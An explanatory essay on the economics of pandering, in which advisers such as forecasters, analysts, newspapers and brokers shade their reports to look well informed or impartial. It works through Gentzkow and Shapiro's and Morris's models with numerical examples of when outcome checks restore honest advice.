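# Checking Advice Against Outcomes as a Remedy for Pandering

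## What pandering is and what it means to check an outcome

In the economics of advice, pandering means that an adviser reports something other than what their evidence supports so that the audience will think better of them. Economists have described it in managers, newspapers, financial analysts and policy experts. Some of their models imply that one remedy is to let the audience find out, soon after hearing the advice, whether it was right. How well this works depends on what the audience wants to learn about the adviser.

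A hypothetical forecaster in New Orleans has to decide what to say on air a few days before January 21, 2025. Her evidence points to heavy snow, but hardly anyone in the city expects it. The one-day snowfall record at the city's airport is 2.7 inches, set in 1963. On January 21 the airport will record 8 inches, according to FOX Weather's *Blizzard blasts Gulf Coast paralyzing communities from Texas to Florida to Carolinas* (2025).

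She is the adviser, who holds relevant information and reports on it. A newspaper, a consultant or an AI system can also be an adviser. The residents are the audience, who will act on her report and form an opinion of her. The state is the fact that the advice is about, here whether heavy snow falls. Her signal is her private and imperfect evidence about the state. A prior is the probability that someone gives to a state before hearing the report.

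Suppose, for illustration, that she and the residents share a prior of 10 per cent for heavy snow, and that her signal is right 95 per cent of the time whether or not it snows. Over 1,000 such occasions, snow falls on 100, and her signal correctly points to snow on 95 of them. On the 900 occasions without snow, it wrongly points to snow 45 times. So when her signal points to snow, snow follows in 95 of 140 cases, or about 68 per cent. An honest forecaster would then tell the city that snow is more likely than not.

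The residents, however, do not know how good her signal is. When she speaks, they can judge her only by her forecast, which most of them find absurd, and a bad forecaster is more likely than a good one to make an absurd forecast. If she expects them to judge her immediately, she does better by leaving snow out of her forecast.

Residents can work out that she faces this temptation, so economists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing their own strategy and beliefs fit behaviour. Complete honesty may not be an equilibrium. If residents believed every report, she would gain by hiding her snow signals, and residents would then be wrong to believe her. There can be an equilibrium in which she hides some of her snow signals, residents know that "no snow" may conceal one, and the city prepares on worse information than she has. There is also always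 a "babbling" equilibrium, in which residents ignore her and she therefore has no reason to say anything informative.

The word "pandering" has other uses. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) applies it to an agent who recommends the better-looking project because the decision maker might otherwise reject every project. That agent wants a project approved, whatever anyone thinks of him. Forecasts can also differ from the evidence for reasons other than pandering. In March 2017 computer models sharply cut the snow they predicted for the big cities of the American Northeast, but National Weather Service forecasters kept their high public forecasts, which for New York City meant 18 to 24 inches. Greg Carbin, chief of forecast operations at the service's Weather Prediction Center, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by The Durango Herald, that they had done so "out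 of extreme caution". By that account, the forecasters were concerned about public safety. But they also said that they did not want to confuse people, and an outsider would struggle to distinguish that worry from a wish not to look indecisive.

### Looking well informed and looking impartial

Two quite different wishes can make an adviser pander, and writers on the subject often run them together.

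One motive for pandering is the wish to look well informed. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Professional advice*, observe that professional advisers such as consultants, judges and politicians often care more about this than about the decisions their clients make. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, give the example of a newspaper with evidence that scientists have achieved cold fusion. A reader who thinks cold fusion very unlikely will conclude that the newspaper has poor sources or poor judgement. Its editors foresee this and hesitate to print the story, even if they believe it. Advisers who want to look well informed therefore drift toward whatever their audience already thinks.

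There is evidence that audiences judge sources this way. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper, whose subjects read studies on whether the death penalty deters crime and rated the studies that agreed with them as more convincing and better done. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that a perfectly rational reader would behave similarly, because someone confident of a fact should expect bad sources to contradict it more often than good ones, though psychologists usually read the result as bias. They also report a survey in which nearly 30 per cent of self-described conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reports, against less than 15 per cent of liberals. For National Public Radio, the figures were under 20 per cent of conservatives and over 35 per cent of liberals. We can't tell from the survey alone whether the politics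 or the trust came first.

The other wish is to look impartial. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, mentions a foreign policy analyst during the Cold War who favoured better relations with Cuba but was not soft on communism. Recommending better relations raised suspicion, because an analyst who was soft on communism would have given the same advice. An adviser whom officials suspect of a hidden agenda loses influence over later decisions, so even an analyst who wasn't vain had a reason to recommend the hard line whatever the evidence showed. Here the adviser avoids the answer that a biased person would give, whether or not the audience expects that answer.

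In New Orleans, the forecaster's wish to look well informed could easily be confused with a wish to look impartial. If residents suspect the television station of hyping storms to keep people watching, "heavy snow" is both the forecast that nobody expects and the one that a station hyping storms would make, so either wish pushes her to play it down. In Buffalo, in a week when everybody expects snow and her evidence agrees, she can forecast honestly and still look well informed, but if she wants to look impartial she is still tempted to play the snow down.

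Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, draw the same distinction between an adviser's reputation for having good information and her reputation about her preferences. Whether checking outcomes cures pandering depends largely on which reputation she is protecting. Snow on the ground is good evidence that a forecaster who predicted it had good information. It is much weaker evidence that she had no stake in predicting it, because a forecaster who hypes snow every week is also right whenever it snows. In Morris's model, pandering can persist even though everyone sees the true state after each decision.

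### The early work on conformity

The idea that advisers conform out of self-interest comes largely from three papers about firms. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows why managers who worry about their standing in the labour market may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993), workers bend their reports toward their supervisor's opinion because the firm has only subjective evaluations on which to base their rewards. In *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors* (Brandenburger and Polak, 1996), managers who care about today's share price make the choice the stock market favours rather than the one their own superior information suggests.

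The three models differ in what the audience sees. In Brandenburger and Polak's model, the stock market observes the decision but never the state. Prendergast's supervisor sees little more. In Overcoming Bias' retelling, *Why Yes Men*, a boss has a rough estimate of some number and pays an employee to produce a better one. If those two estimates are all anyone will ever learn about the number, the boss can reward the employee only for coming close to the boss's own estimate. The employee then has an incentive to put effort into finding out what the boss thinks.

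The economist Walter Block argued in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"* (2001) that firms full of yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem lies in government, which lacks the market's automatic feedback. His point about feedback is sound but incomplete. Brandenburger and Polak's managers conform to the market itself, because the share price responds to their choice before profits can.

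The managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model herd even though their profits eventually become known in the labour market. Scharfstein and Stein thought that this herding required good managers to make correlated mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original paper, showed that this is required only in a special case, which with symmetric signals is a prior of exactly 50–50. So an audience that learns the truth does not automatically get honest advice, even from an adviser who only wants to look competent.

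### Four conditions for checking an outcome

Outcome verification means that the audience learns the true state after the report and judges the adviser with that knowledge. Four conditions have to hold:

1. The adviser makes a concrete claim, one that some possible event would show to be wrong.
2. The audience observes the outcome.
3. It does so before it judges the adviser.
4. It credits the outcome to that adviser.

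A forecast of "eight inches at the airport on Tuesday" meets the first condition, unlike "a wintry spell ahead." Gentzkow and Shapiro expect less slant where predictions are concrete and outcomes are known immediately, as with weather, sports and stock returns, and more in coverage of a foreign war or rival tax policies. The second and third conditions are often a matter of luck, so their model gives the audience a probability, μ, of learning the truth before judging. This checking probability ranges from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

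The fourth condition is easy to overlook. If every station in New Orleans misses the snow, residents may well decide that nobody could have predicted it. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) calls this part of Scharfstein and Stein's argument "share the blame", meaning that for any given result, the market thinks better of a manager who did what the others did. The outcome is public, but it has little effect on any one adviser's reputation.

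Several familiar practices resemble outcome verification but do not check advice against the actual state of the world. One is reviewing an adviser's reasoning. A review can catch blunders long before any outcome arrives, but the reviewer's prior beliefs affect the judgment. Lord, Ross and Lepper's subjects were reviewing reasoning when they rated studies that agreed with their views as better done. An adviser who expects such a review still has the original reason to pander.

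A second opinion gives the audience another signal, which may be wrong in the same direction as the first. It can even prevent the audience from checking the outcome. Liu and Sanyal (2011), in *When Second Opinions Hurt*, model a decision maker who may cancel a reform after hearing unfavourable news partway through, and so never learn whether it would have worked. The chance of cancellation encourages less well-informed experts to recommend the reform more often.

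Audience satisfaction is even further from a check on outcomes. Viewers can be satisfied with a forecaster even if nobody has measured the snowfall, and the Fox and NPR figures suggest that much of their satisfaction may come from agreement.

Some advice, such as a probability forecast, fits the definition badly. If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of snow on Tuesday, neither snow nor a dry day can show that the number was wrong. The claim becomes concrete only as one of a series, and the series has to be long. If the things to which she gives 70 per cent actually happen half the time, there is still about a one in six chance that seven or more out of ten will come true. With a hundred forecasts, the chance that seventy or more will come true is less than one in ten thousand. The audience therefore has to judge a record, which somebody has to keep. After a badly missed snow forecast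 for New York in January 2015, the director of the National Weather Service, Louis Uccellini, said that the agency had to make the uncertainties clear, as MPR News' *Your local meteorologist* (2015) reports. Stating the uncertainty makes each forecast more honest but harder to mark right or wrong on its own.

A policy that nobody tries fails the second condition. If an economist advises against a tax cut and the government drops it, nobody sees what the tax cut would have done, so the advice can't be checked. The models mostly exclude this problem by assumption. Ottaviani and Sørensen, for example, assume that the report affects neither the state nor what the audience can observe of it.

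Their assumption also rules out warnings that prevent the harm they predict. The forecaster has an advantage over most advisers, because nothing the city does will change the snowfall. But if she warns of pile-ups on the interstate and the city closes it, the empty road does not show that she was wrong. Her claim was about what would happen if the city did not act, which nobody will observe.

### Payment by rule and judgement by opinion

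The audience can use the outcome in two ways. It can commit in advance to paying the adviser by a formula, such as $100 for each correct call. Or it can form whatever opinion of the adviser seems reasonable after seeing the outcome, which is what "reputation" ordinarily means.

Under the $100 rule, the New Orleans forecaster, who believes in snow at 68 per cent, expects $68 from saying "snow" and $32 from saying "no snow". Residents' opinion of her does not affect her pay. But a fixed rule can still reward exaggeration. Suppose the station asks for a probability and pays her $100 multiplied by the probability she gave to whatever happened. She would earn about $56 on average by stating her true 68 per cent, and $68 by announcing 100 per cent. Prendergast concluded that firms may do best to give up incentive contracts in order to keep workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity,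 and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports.

An audience's opinion of an adviser is harder to design, because a reasonable audience uses everything it knows, including its guess about how the adviser behaves, and cannot easily commit to doing otherwise. Morris finds that a decision maker would sometimes gain by promising to ignore what early advice reveals about the adviser's motives, if the promise were credible. Newspaper readers and voters are in the same position, because they have no contract in which to make such a promise.

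Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested judgement by opinion in the laboratory. Their evaluators rated reporters by comparing every report with the realised state. Reporters were more likely to tell the truth when the state was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed that reporters always tell the truth.

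## How the chance of being checked reduces pandering to what people believe

Gentzkow and Shapiro published a widely cited version of the argument for checking in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2006. They wrote about newspapers and broadcasters, but their reasoning applies to any adviser who wants to look well informed. Nobody in their model suspects the adviser of a hidden agenda.

Suppose clients ask an analyst whether a merger will go through, and she can answer only "yes" or "no". Before hearing from her, they think the merger will go through with probability θ, here 60 per cent. A share λ of analysts, here 30 per cent, are high-quality and always know the answer. The rest are ordinary, and their signal is right with probability π, here 70 per cent, whichever way the merger goes. Each analyst knows which kind she is. The clients hear her report and act on it. With probability μ,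 they then learn whether the merger went through before they form an opinion of her. Her reputation is the probability they assign to her being high-quality, which starts at 30 per cent.

### The argument in four premises

The first premise is that the audience cannot directly see how good the adviser's information is. Clients can look at an analyst's degrees and record, and in the model λ is the opinion they hold after looking. A record is of limited help because it consists of earlier reports, only some of which clients could check. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* points out that many news stories are never conclusively shown to be true or false.

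Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014), in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, a survey of the theory, accept that the distortion depends on the adviser being unable to commit to always reporting what she finds. She could announce such a policy, but it usually wouldn't bind her, because clients never see her signal and so can't tell whether she is keeping her promise.

When nobody has checked a report, clients can rationally treat its agreement with their beliefs as evidence of the analyst's quality. Suppose they expect 60 per cent of such mergers to succeed, and so expect a high-quality analyst to say "yes" 60 per cent of the time. An honest ordinary analyst, whose signal is right 70 per cent of the time, says "yes" when the merger will succeed and her signal is right (0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42) or when it will fail and her signal is wrong (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12), which adds up to 54 per cent. A high-quality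 analyst is therefore slightly more likely to say "yes". If clients expect honesty, Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability on new evidence) moves an analyst's reputation, the probability they assign to her being high-quality, from 30 per cent to 32.3 per cent after a "yes" and to 27.1 per cent after a "no".

The link holds even if good analysts sometimes make mistakes. In an appendix, Gentzkow and Shapiro prove it for any set of possible reports, provided that a report from a high-quality source shifts the odds between the two states further than the same report from a low-quality one.

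The more serious doubt is whether audiences reason this way or simply enjoy agreement. Gentzkow and colleagues also review models in which readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed, and an outlet gains readers by distorting the news as long as that pleasure outweighs the loss of information. Checks would do much less in these models, because readers have no mistaken belief about the outlet's accuracy for the truth to correct. So the argument applies to audiences who want to know the answer, rather than to those who want agreement.

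Premise 3 is that the adviser wants a high rating and that her report affects her only through that rating. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite media firms' spending on accuracy as evidence that the firms care about it. The president of NBC News estimated that covering the war in Afghanistan would cost each network about $1 million a week, a tenth of its weekly spending. But some owners also want their readers to vote or act in a particular way, and will accept lower profits if they want this badly enough. The model leaves such owners out.

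The model also leaves out most of a career, since the analyst makes one report and receives one rating. Klein and Mylovanov (2017), in *Will truth out?*, find that a sufficiently patient adviser gains a reason to report her true opinion if the horizon is long enough, an effect that short models miss. This objection strengthens the case for honesty, but it applies little to an analyst whose contract is soon up for renewal.

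The fourth premise is that a check exposes a false report. High-quality analysts never err in the model, so one wrong call proves that an analyst is ordinary and reduces her reputation to zero. Real audiences are more forgiving, because even the best advisers make mistakes. If high-quality analysts are right 90 per cent of the time, a wrong call leaves an analyst with a reputation of 12.5 per cent instead of zero, but a "no" also looks less suspicious to begin with. In the calculation below, the checking probability needed to keep her honest rises only from about 25 to about 27 per cent.

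A much more damaging objection to premise 4 is that the adviser may influence whether a check happens, whereas the model makes a check equally likely whatever she says. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2020), in *Reputation and news suppression in the media industry*, consider a newspaper that can print a corruption scandal, in which case a court may eventually establish the truth, or print ordinary news, in which case nobody investigates. A greater chance of a check after publication then gives the paper more reason to withhold the scandal, even when readers think scandal and no scandal equally likely. Their example is *Newsweek*, whose editor held back the Lewinsky story in January 1998 and later said that an error could have been "a mortal blow to Newsweek's reputation". The Drudge Report, which had far less to lose, published the story.

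A related difficulty arises in Lukyanov and Vlasova's (2025) model, where the expert's reputation affects how much effort people put into carrying out her advice, and therefore how much the outcome reveals about her. When failures reveal at least as much as successes, a better reputation makes her more conservative in what she recommends. The merger case avoids both problems because it is set up so that the deal closes or collapses regardless of what the analyst says.

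### Do the best advisers report honestly?

Premises 2 and 4 both depend on the assumption that high-quality advisers always report what they know, which looks naive. An excellent analyst wants a good reputation too, so if she knows that a merger will fail but her clients expect it to succeed, she may be tempted to tell them it will succeed.

In an appendix, Gentzkow and Shapiro let the excellent analyst choose what to report. Honest reporting by her remains an equilibrium as long as there is some chance of a check. She is certain of the outcome, so a check can only confirm her honest report, whereas an ordinary analyst's honest report could turn out to be wrong. Whenever the ordinary analyst is willing to report her signal, the excellent one therefore strictly prefers to report hers.

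In some other equilibria, excellent analysts lie part of the time. Gentzkow and Shapiro reject these as unstable because if excellent analysts began to say "yes" slightly more often, "yes" would become a better sign of excellence, and they would want to say it even more often.

There is also an equilibrium in which every analyst always says "yes" because clients would take a "no" as proof of mediocrity. Even if every report is checked, this can persist, because when everybody says "yes", clients can't learn who is good from a wrong "yes". Gentzkow and Shapiro set this equilibrium aside because such reports are worthless to the audience, but that doesn't show that it can't happen. When checks are frequent, it requires a peculiar belief, since clients would have to hold a "no" against an analyst even after the merger had collapsed. The belief is easier to sustain when checks are rare, and a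 profession in which nobody ever dissents might be an example.

The rest of the argument assumes that high-quality advisers are honest.

### No checks at all

With no checks, the clients' opinion of the analyst can depend only on whether she said "yes" or "no", and in equilibrium both answers must earn her the same reputation. If "yes" earned a better one, every ordinary analyst would always say "yes". Only high-quality analysts would then ever say "no", so "no" would earn a perfect reputation, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out a better reputation for "no".

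They do so only if ordinary analysts say "yes" exactly as often as high-quality ones, which is with probability θ. An honest ordinary analyst says it too rarely, so she has to turn some share x of her "no" signals into "yes" reports:

θπ + (1−θ)(1−π) + x[θ(1−π) + (1−θ)π] = θ

The term in square brackets is the probability that she receives a "no" signal. Solving for x gives

x = (2θ−1)(1−π) / [θ(1−π) + (1−θ)π]

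In the merger case, 54 per cent of her signals are "yes" and 46 per cent are "no". She needs to report "yes" 60 per cent of the time, so she misreports 0.06/0.46, or about 13 per cent, of her "no" signals.

The New Orleans forecaster has a stronger temptation. Her signal points to snow 140 times in 1,000, but a perfect forecaster would announce it only 100 times, so she hides 40 of the 140 snow signals, or 29 per cent. On average, she then warns the city of 68 of the 100 snowfalls instead of 95. This damage hardly shows in the share of her forecasts that are correct, which falls only from 95 per cent to just under 94, because most occasions have no snow and hiding snow signals also avoids some false alarms.

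The share x rises as the audience becomes more confident and falls as the adviser's signal improves. It does not depend on λ. Even a very small chance that an adviser is excellent gives every ordinary adviser a reason to imitate an excellent one.

The formula describes the most informative of several equilibria. In another, an ordinary analyst ignores her signal and says "yes" at random 60 per cent of the time, the same rate as high-quality analysts. Any positive chance of a check, however small, removes these other equilibria.

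Pandering can also lower the analyst's own profits. Gentzkow and Shapiro show (Proposition 2) that when high-quality analysts are rare enough, and the distortion doesn't vanish as they become rarer, a rule forcing every analyst to report honestly would raise the analyst's profits and leave clients no worse off. Clients would pay more for honest reports. Honest reporting would also reveal more about which analysts are high-quality, which hurts an ordinary analyst, but she has little reputation to lose when almost no analysts are high-quality.

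### Certain checks

Now suppose the clients always learn what happened to the merger. If they expect honesty, a correct call raises an analyst's reputation to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), or 38 per cent, and a wrong one cuts it to zero. She should therefore name the outcome she thinks more likely. If her prior was one half, a "no" signal leaves her 70 per cent sure that the merger will fail, so she says "no".

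This requires a correct "yes" and a correct "no" to earn the same reputation, and in equilibrium they do. If a correct "yes" earned more, ordinary analysts might lean toward "yes". They would then be right about successful mergers more often than about failed ones, which would make a correct "yes" less impressive than a correct "no".

In a laboratory experiment by Meloso and colleagues, reporters often pandered even when honesty was an equilibrium. Each ball had a coloured shell, which the reporter saw, and a hidden core, whose colour was the state. In the version with a mild prior, six cores in ten were blue. Six of the nine orange-shelled balls in the two urns had orange cores, so a reporter who saw an orange shell had good reason to report orange. Reporters still often said "blue" after seeing one, and learned not to only with computerised evaluators programmed to treat every report as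 honest. Although reports were certain to be checked, reporters had a reason to be honest only if they expected the evaluator to trust them.

### Checks that come some of the time

When the chance of a check is between the extremes, an ordinary analyst with a "no" signal weighs the gain from saying "yes" if no check comes against the probable loss if one does. Suppose that her payoff equals her reputation, that her own prior was one half, and that clients expect honesty.

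1. Without a check, "yes" earns 32.3 and "no" earns 27.1. Misreporting gains her 5.1 percentage points (the figures are rounded).
2. With a check, "yes" is right 30 per cent of the time and earns 38.0 when it is, an average of 11.4. "No" is right 70 per cent of the time, an average of 26.6. Misreporting loses her 15.2 points.
3. The two balance when (1−μ) × 5.1 = μ × 15.2, which gives μ = 5.1/20.3, or about 0.25.

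If clients learn the truth at least a quarter of the time, she reports honestly.

When the chance of a check (μ) is below a quarter, she can't always be honest, because if clients expected honesty, she would gain by misreporting. She can't always misreport either, because a "no" would then mark out a high-quality analyst. She misreports just often enough to be indifferent, which at μ = 0.1 is 8.3 per cent of her "no" signals. Clients allow for this, so an unchecked "yes" now earns 30.8 points and an unchecked "no" 28.9, a gap of only 1.9. A correct "no" now earns more than a correct "yes", 40.0 against 37.2, because ordinary analysts sometimes suppress it. If she is checked, she loses 0.7 × 40.0 − 0.3 × 37.2, or 16.9 points, on average by misreporting. Weighted by their chances, the gain (0.9 × 1.9) and the loss (0.1 × 16.9) are both about 1.7.

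By Proposition 1, an ordinary adviser always truthfully reports a signal that agrees with what the audience believes. She misreports an unwelcome signal with a probability that falls as the chance of a check, μ, rises, and that probability reaches zero at a threshold below 1. The threshold is below 1 because she strictly prefers honesty when a check is certain, and she still prefers it when the chance is slightly lower.

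The adviser's own prior makes a considerable difference. If she shares her clients' 60 per cent confidence in the merger, she still gives it a 39 per cent chance after a "no" signal (0.18/0.46). She then loses only 8.3 points by misreporting if she is checked, and the threshold rises to 5.1/13.4, or about 0.38. The table gives the share of "no" signals that she misreports in each case.

| Checking probability μ | Her own prior is one half | She shares the clients' prior of 60 per cent |
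|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 3% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 3% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

These percentages don't carry over to a real newsroom or bank, because they depend on the assumption that payoff equals reputation. An analyst who would lose her job over a single exposed error has more to fear from a check, so rarer checks would keep her honest. Even in those settings, pandering can stop entirely without a check being certain, at least while the premises hold.

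Gentzkow and Shapiro extend the model to evidence that varies in strength. The adviser then gives the unwelcome answer only when the evidence for it is strong enough, and a higher chance of being checked lowers the strength she requires. Pandering in this version means suppressing weak or moderate evidence against the audience's view, which an editor could easily describe as caution.

### Why the audience must not be too sure

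In the model, the audience's confidence in the expected answer, θ, must be lower than the accuracy of an ordinary adviser's signal, π. Otherwise an ordinary adviser's contrary signal wouldn't change the audience's mind. Similarly, the adviser's own prior must lie between 1−π and π, so that she believes her signal whichever way it points.

Checks work because of the second condition. A check rewards her for naming the outcome she thinks more likely, which matches reporting her signal only if the signal can change her mind. When she shares the audience's prior, the two conditions become the same, and the threshold rises quickly as that prior approaches her accuracy of 70 per cent. It is 0.38 at a prior of 60 per cent, 0.64 at 65 per cent, and close to 1 just below 70 per cent. At that point, a "no" signal leaves her thinking the two outcomes almost equally likely, so a check gives her hardly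 any reason to prefer "no".

An adviser who starts with no leaning either way is easier to keep honest. If her prior stays at one half while the audience's rises toward 70 per cent, the chance of being checked needed to keep her honest increases only to about 0.41.

The New Orleans forecaster narrowly meets the condition, with a 90 per cent prior against snow and a signal that is 95 per cent accurate. If her signal were only 85 per cent accurate, the chance of snow after a snow signal would be about 39 per cent, and even a forecaster who expected to be checked would do best to say "no snow".

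### Rivals as a source of checks

Readers can see whether a merger closes or collapses, but most news stories have no public event that settles them. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore ask whether competing outlets can check a report instead. In this version of their model, one newspaper has a scoop and reports first. Its rivals then learn the truth for certain and publish follow-ups, which some readers see. There is also a small chance that the truth comes out in some other way.

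The rivals report honestly. An ordinary rival that knows the truth is as well informed as a high-quality one, so it doesn't need to slant its report toward what readers believe to look like one, and a lie might be exposed. With more rivals, a reader is more likely to see at least one follow-up, so the newspaper with the scoop is more likely to be checked. With enough independent rivals, it becomes fully honest (Proposition 3).

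The follow-ups can keep the paper honest without reaching every reader. Suppose the priors and accuracies are the same as in the merger case, and readers have a 10 per cent chance of learning the truth without the rivals' help. If the paper's own prior is one half, readers' total chance of learning the truth must be about 25 per cent for it to report honestly. Follow-ups that reach 17 per cent of readers are enough, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.17 is about 0.25. If the paper shares its readers' prior, the follow-ups must reach about 31 per cent.

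Several jointly owned papers distort their reports exactly as much as one paper does, if they are all of the same quality and readers judge the owner as a whole (Proposition 4). If one paper contradicted another's scoop, readers would know that the owner's papers are ordinary, so every follow-up confirms the original story, whether or not it is true. The result weakens if the papers differ in quality, because the owner might then sacrifice one paper's reputation to improve another's.

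Gentzkow and Shapiro support the claim about rivals with several episodes and data on election coverage. In September 2004 CBS broadcast documents about President Bush's National Guard service that later looked fabricated, and it had to apologise. Shapiro told Chicago Booth, "If everything was owned by CBS, we might not have seen this response." CBS also held back photographs of abuse at the Abu Ghraib prison for two weeks at the request of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It aired them after learning that Seymour Hersh was preparing the same story for *The New Yorker*.

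In both cases rivals brought out the facts, but neither is clearly a case of pandering to an audience. The first was apparently an error, and the second, as Gentzkow and Shapiro acknowledge, was a response to government pressure. They also compare Syria, where state-owned newspapers ignored the beheading of an American in Iraq, with Lebanon, where most newspapers reported it. This comparison has the same weakness, because state ownership is enough to explain the Syrian newspapers' silence, whether or not reputation mattered.

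The theory's weakest assumption is that rivals know the truth for certain. A rival with imperfect evidence and the same readers has the same reason to lean toward those readers' beliefs, so its follow-up may repeat the original distortion. Rivals may also want to hurt the paper that broke the story. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that this hostility can do harm or good. If readers can't verify a follow-up, a hostile rival may lie. If follow-ups are verifiable but expensive, hostility helps, because a rival that wouldn't pay to confirm a true story may pay to expose a false one.

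When publishing a story can cause it to be checked, the timing of outlets' decisions also matters. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez find that when a prestigious outlet decides first and a smaller, less reputable one can then publish what the first passes up, the prestigious outlet may still suppress the scoop, so some news appears only in the smaller outlet. It is also possible that neither publishes. When the two decide simultaneously, there is an equilibrium in which both publish and none in which both stay silent.

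### Audiences that disagree

So far everyone in the audience has held the same prior. Gentzkow and Shapiro next suppose two equally large groups of readers, one giving 60 per cent to an answer and the other 40 per cent, to use the same numbers as before. There are two outlets, each with a prior of one half, and each reader follows only one of them. Apart from coincidences in the payoffs, only three kinds of equilibrium are possible (Proposition 5):

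- Each group has its own outlet, which slants toward that group's beliefs.
- Everybody reads one honest outlet, and the other, which would slant, has no readers.
- Both outlets are honest and divide each group evenly.

The two honest equilibria exist because the outlet's readers are split equally between the two groups. If nobody checks, a "yes" pleases one half exactly as much as it displeases the other, so the outlet gains nothing by slanting. Any chance of a check then makes it prefer honesty, so in this model it has to be honest.

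In the split market, each outlet behaves like a monopolist whose readers agree with one another. With almost no checks, it misreports 13 per cent of unwelcome signals. A reader expects to be right 68.7 per cent of the time if she follows an ordinary outlet on her own side, 66.1 per cent if she follows one on the other side, and 70 per cent if she follows an ordinary outlet that is honest. So she sensibly prefers the outlet that slants her way, even though she would be better off if it didn't slant at all. The outlet can't easily win her over by becoming honest, because she sees only its reports, and more of them would then contradict her beliefs.

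More frequent checks make the two outlets' reports more accurate and more alike. With these numbers, both outlets are honest once readers learn the truth about a quarter of the time. Below that rate, the model doesn't determine whether the market splits.

If readers enjoy agreement for its own sake, adding a second outlet can increase pandering. Gentzkow and colleagues show that a single outlet serving two groups whose beliefs are not too far apart stays neutral to avoid losing either group. Two competing outlets each take a side, and they distort the facts to do so when readers' taste for agreement is strong enough.

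A split audience also undermines the checks that rivals provide. Those checks depend on readers seeing a follow-up in a different outlet from the one that broke the story. In the split market each reader sees only one outlet, so a correction printed by the other side never reaches the readers whose opinion matters to the outlet that got the story wrong. Checks then have to come from events that both groups observe, such as a merger collapsing or a candidate losing.

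## Why being proved right does not clear an adviser suspected of bias

The analyst in the merger example stays honest if her clients learn the outcome about a quarter of the time, but her clients never suspect her of secretly working for one of the companies. Morris studies an audience that has such suspicions. This audience sees the true state after every decision, so the checking probability is already 1, yet advisers with nothing to hide may still avoid telling the truth.

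### A broker who may have stock to unload

In one of Morris's examples, an investor decides how much to put into a risky asset. The asset is equally likely to do well or badly, and the investor has no view of his own, so there is no expected answer to conform to. His broker has a signal that is right with probability γ, between 1/2 and 1. She says "buy" or "don't buy". He then invests an amount, on a scale from 0 to 1, equal to the probability he gives to the asset doing well. Both see how the asset did, he revises his opinion of her, and they repeat the process once with a new asset.

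The broker may be impartial, in which case she wants exactly what the investor wants. Or she may be biased and want him to invest as much as possible, perhaps because she has surplus stock to unload, so "buy" is the suspect answer and "don't buy" the safe one. Her reputation, λ, is the probability he gives to her being impartial. The mathematics is the same if her bias comes from a prior conviction that every asset will do well rather than from greed.

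The second period is the last, so neither kind of broker has a reputation to protect. The impartial broker reports her signal and the biased one always says "buy". The investor knows that "don't buy" is an honest report, since only an impartial broker would say it, but he discounts "buy". If the signal is right 75 per cent of the time, "buy" from a broker with a reputation of 0.5 raises his confidence in the asset from 50 to 58 per cent. From a broker with a reputation of 0.9, it raises it to 70 per cent. In the basic model, both kinds of broker care about their reputation only because a better one gives them this extra influence.

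If advice in the first period carries any information, the biased broker must say "buy" more often than the impartial one. If she didn't, "buy" would not harm her reputation, and since it also gets the investor to invest more, she would say it every time, which is more often than an impartial broker would. So she says "buy" whenever her signal is favourable, and after an unfavourable signal she lies with some probability ν.

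### How the outcome changes her reputation

Suppose for now that the impartial broker is honest. If the asset does well, she will have said "buy" with probability γ, and a biased broker with probability γ + (1−γ)ν. Bayes' rule then gives the reputation of a broker who said "buy" and was right:

λγ / (λγ + (1−λ)[γ + (1−γ)ν])

If the asset does badly, an impartial broker will have said "buy" with probability 1−γ and a biased one with probability 1−γ + γν. Someone who said "buy" and was wrong is left with

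λ(1−γ) / (λ(1−γ) + (1−λ)[1−γ + γν])

After "don't buy" the outcome drops out of the formula, because a biased broker gives that answer 1−ν times as often as an impartial one in either state:

λ / (λ + (1−λ)(1−ν))

In one example, signal accuracy is 0.75, a broker's initial reputation is 0.5, and biased brokers say "buy" half the time when their signal is unfavourable. If 400 impartial and 400 biased brokers advise on an asset that does well, 300 in each group have a favourable signal and say "buy". Another 50 biased brokers say "buy" despite an unfavourable signal. Only 300 of the 650 brokers who were right are impartial, so being right lowers a broker's reputation from 0.5 to 0.46. If the asset does badly, 100 impartial and 250 biased brokers say "buy", and being wrong lowers a broker's reputation to 0.29. Saying "don't buy" raises it to 0.67 whether the asset does well or badly.

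The table repeats the calculation for biased brokers who lie less or more, and also shows the reputation a broker would earn by saying "buy" if nobody saw the outcome.

| Share of unfavourable signals the biased broker lies about | "Buy", outcome unseen | "Buy", proved right | "Buy", proved wrong | "Don't buy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
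| 100% | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

A "buy" that proves right damages the broker's reputation for impartiality less than one that nobody checks, but it still leaves her below the 0.5 she started with. The asset's success suggests that her signal was favourable, but a biased broker with a favourable signal would have said "buy" too, as would some biased brokers with an unfavourable one. Even a broker who knew that the asset would do well would look more impartial if she said "don't buy".

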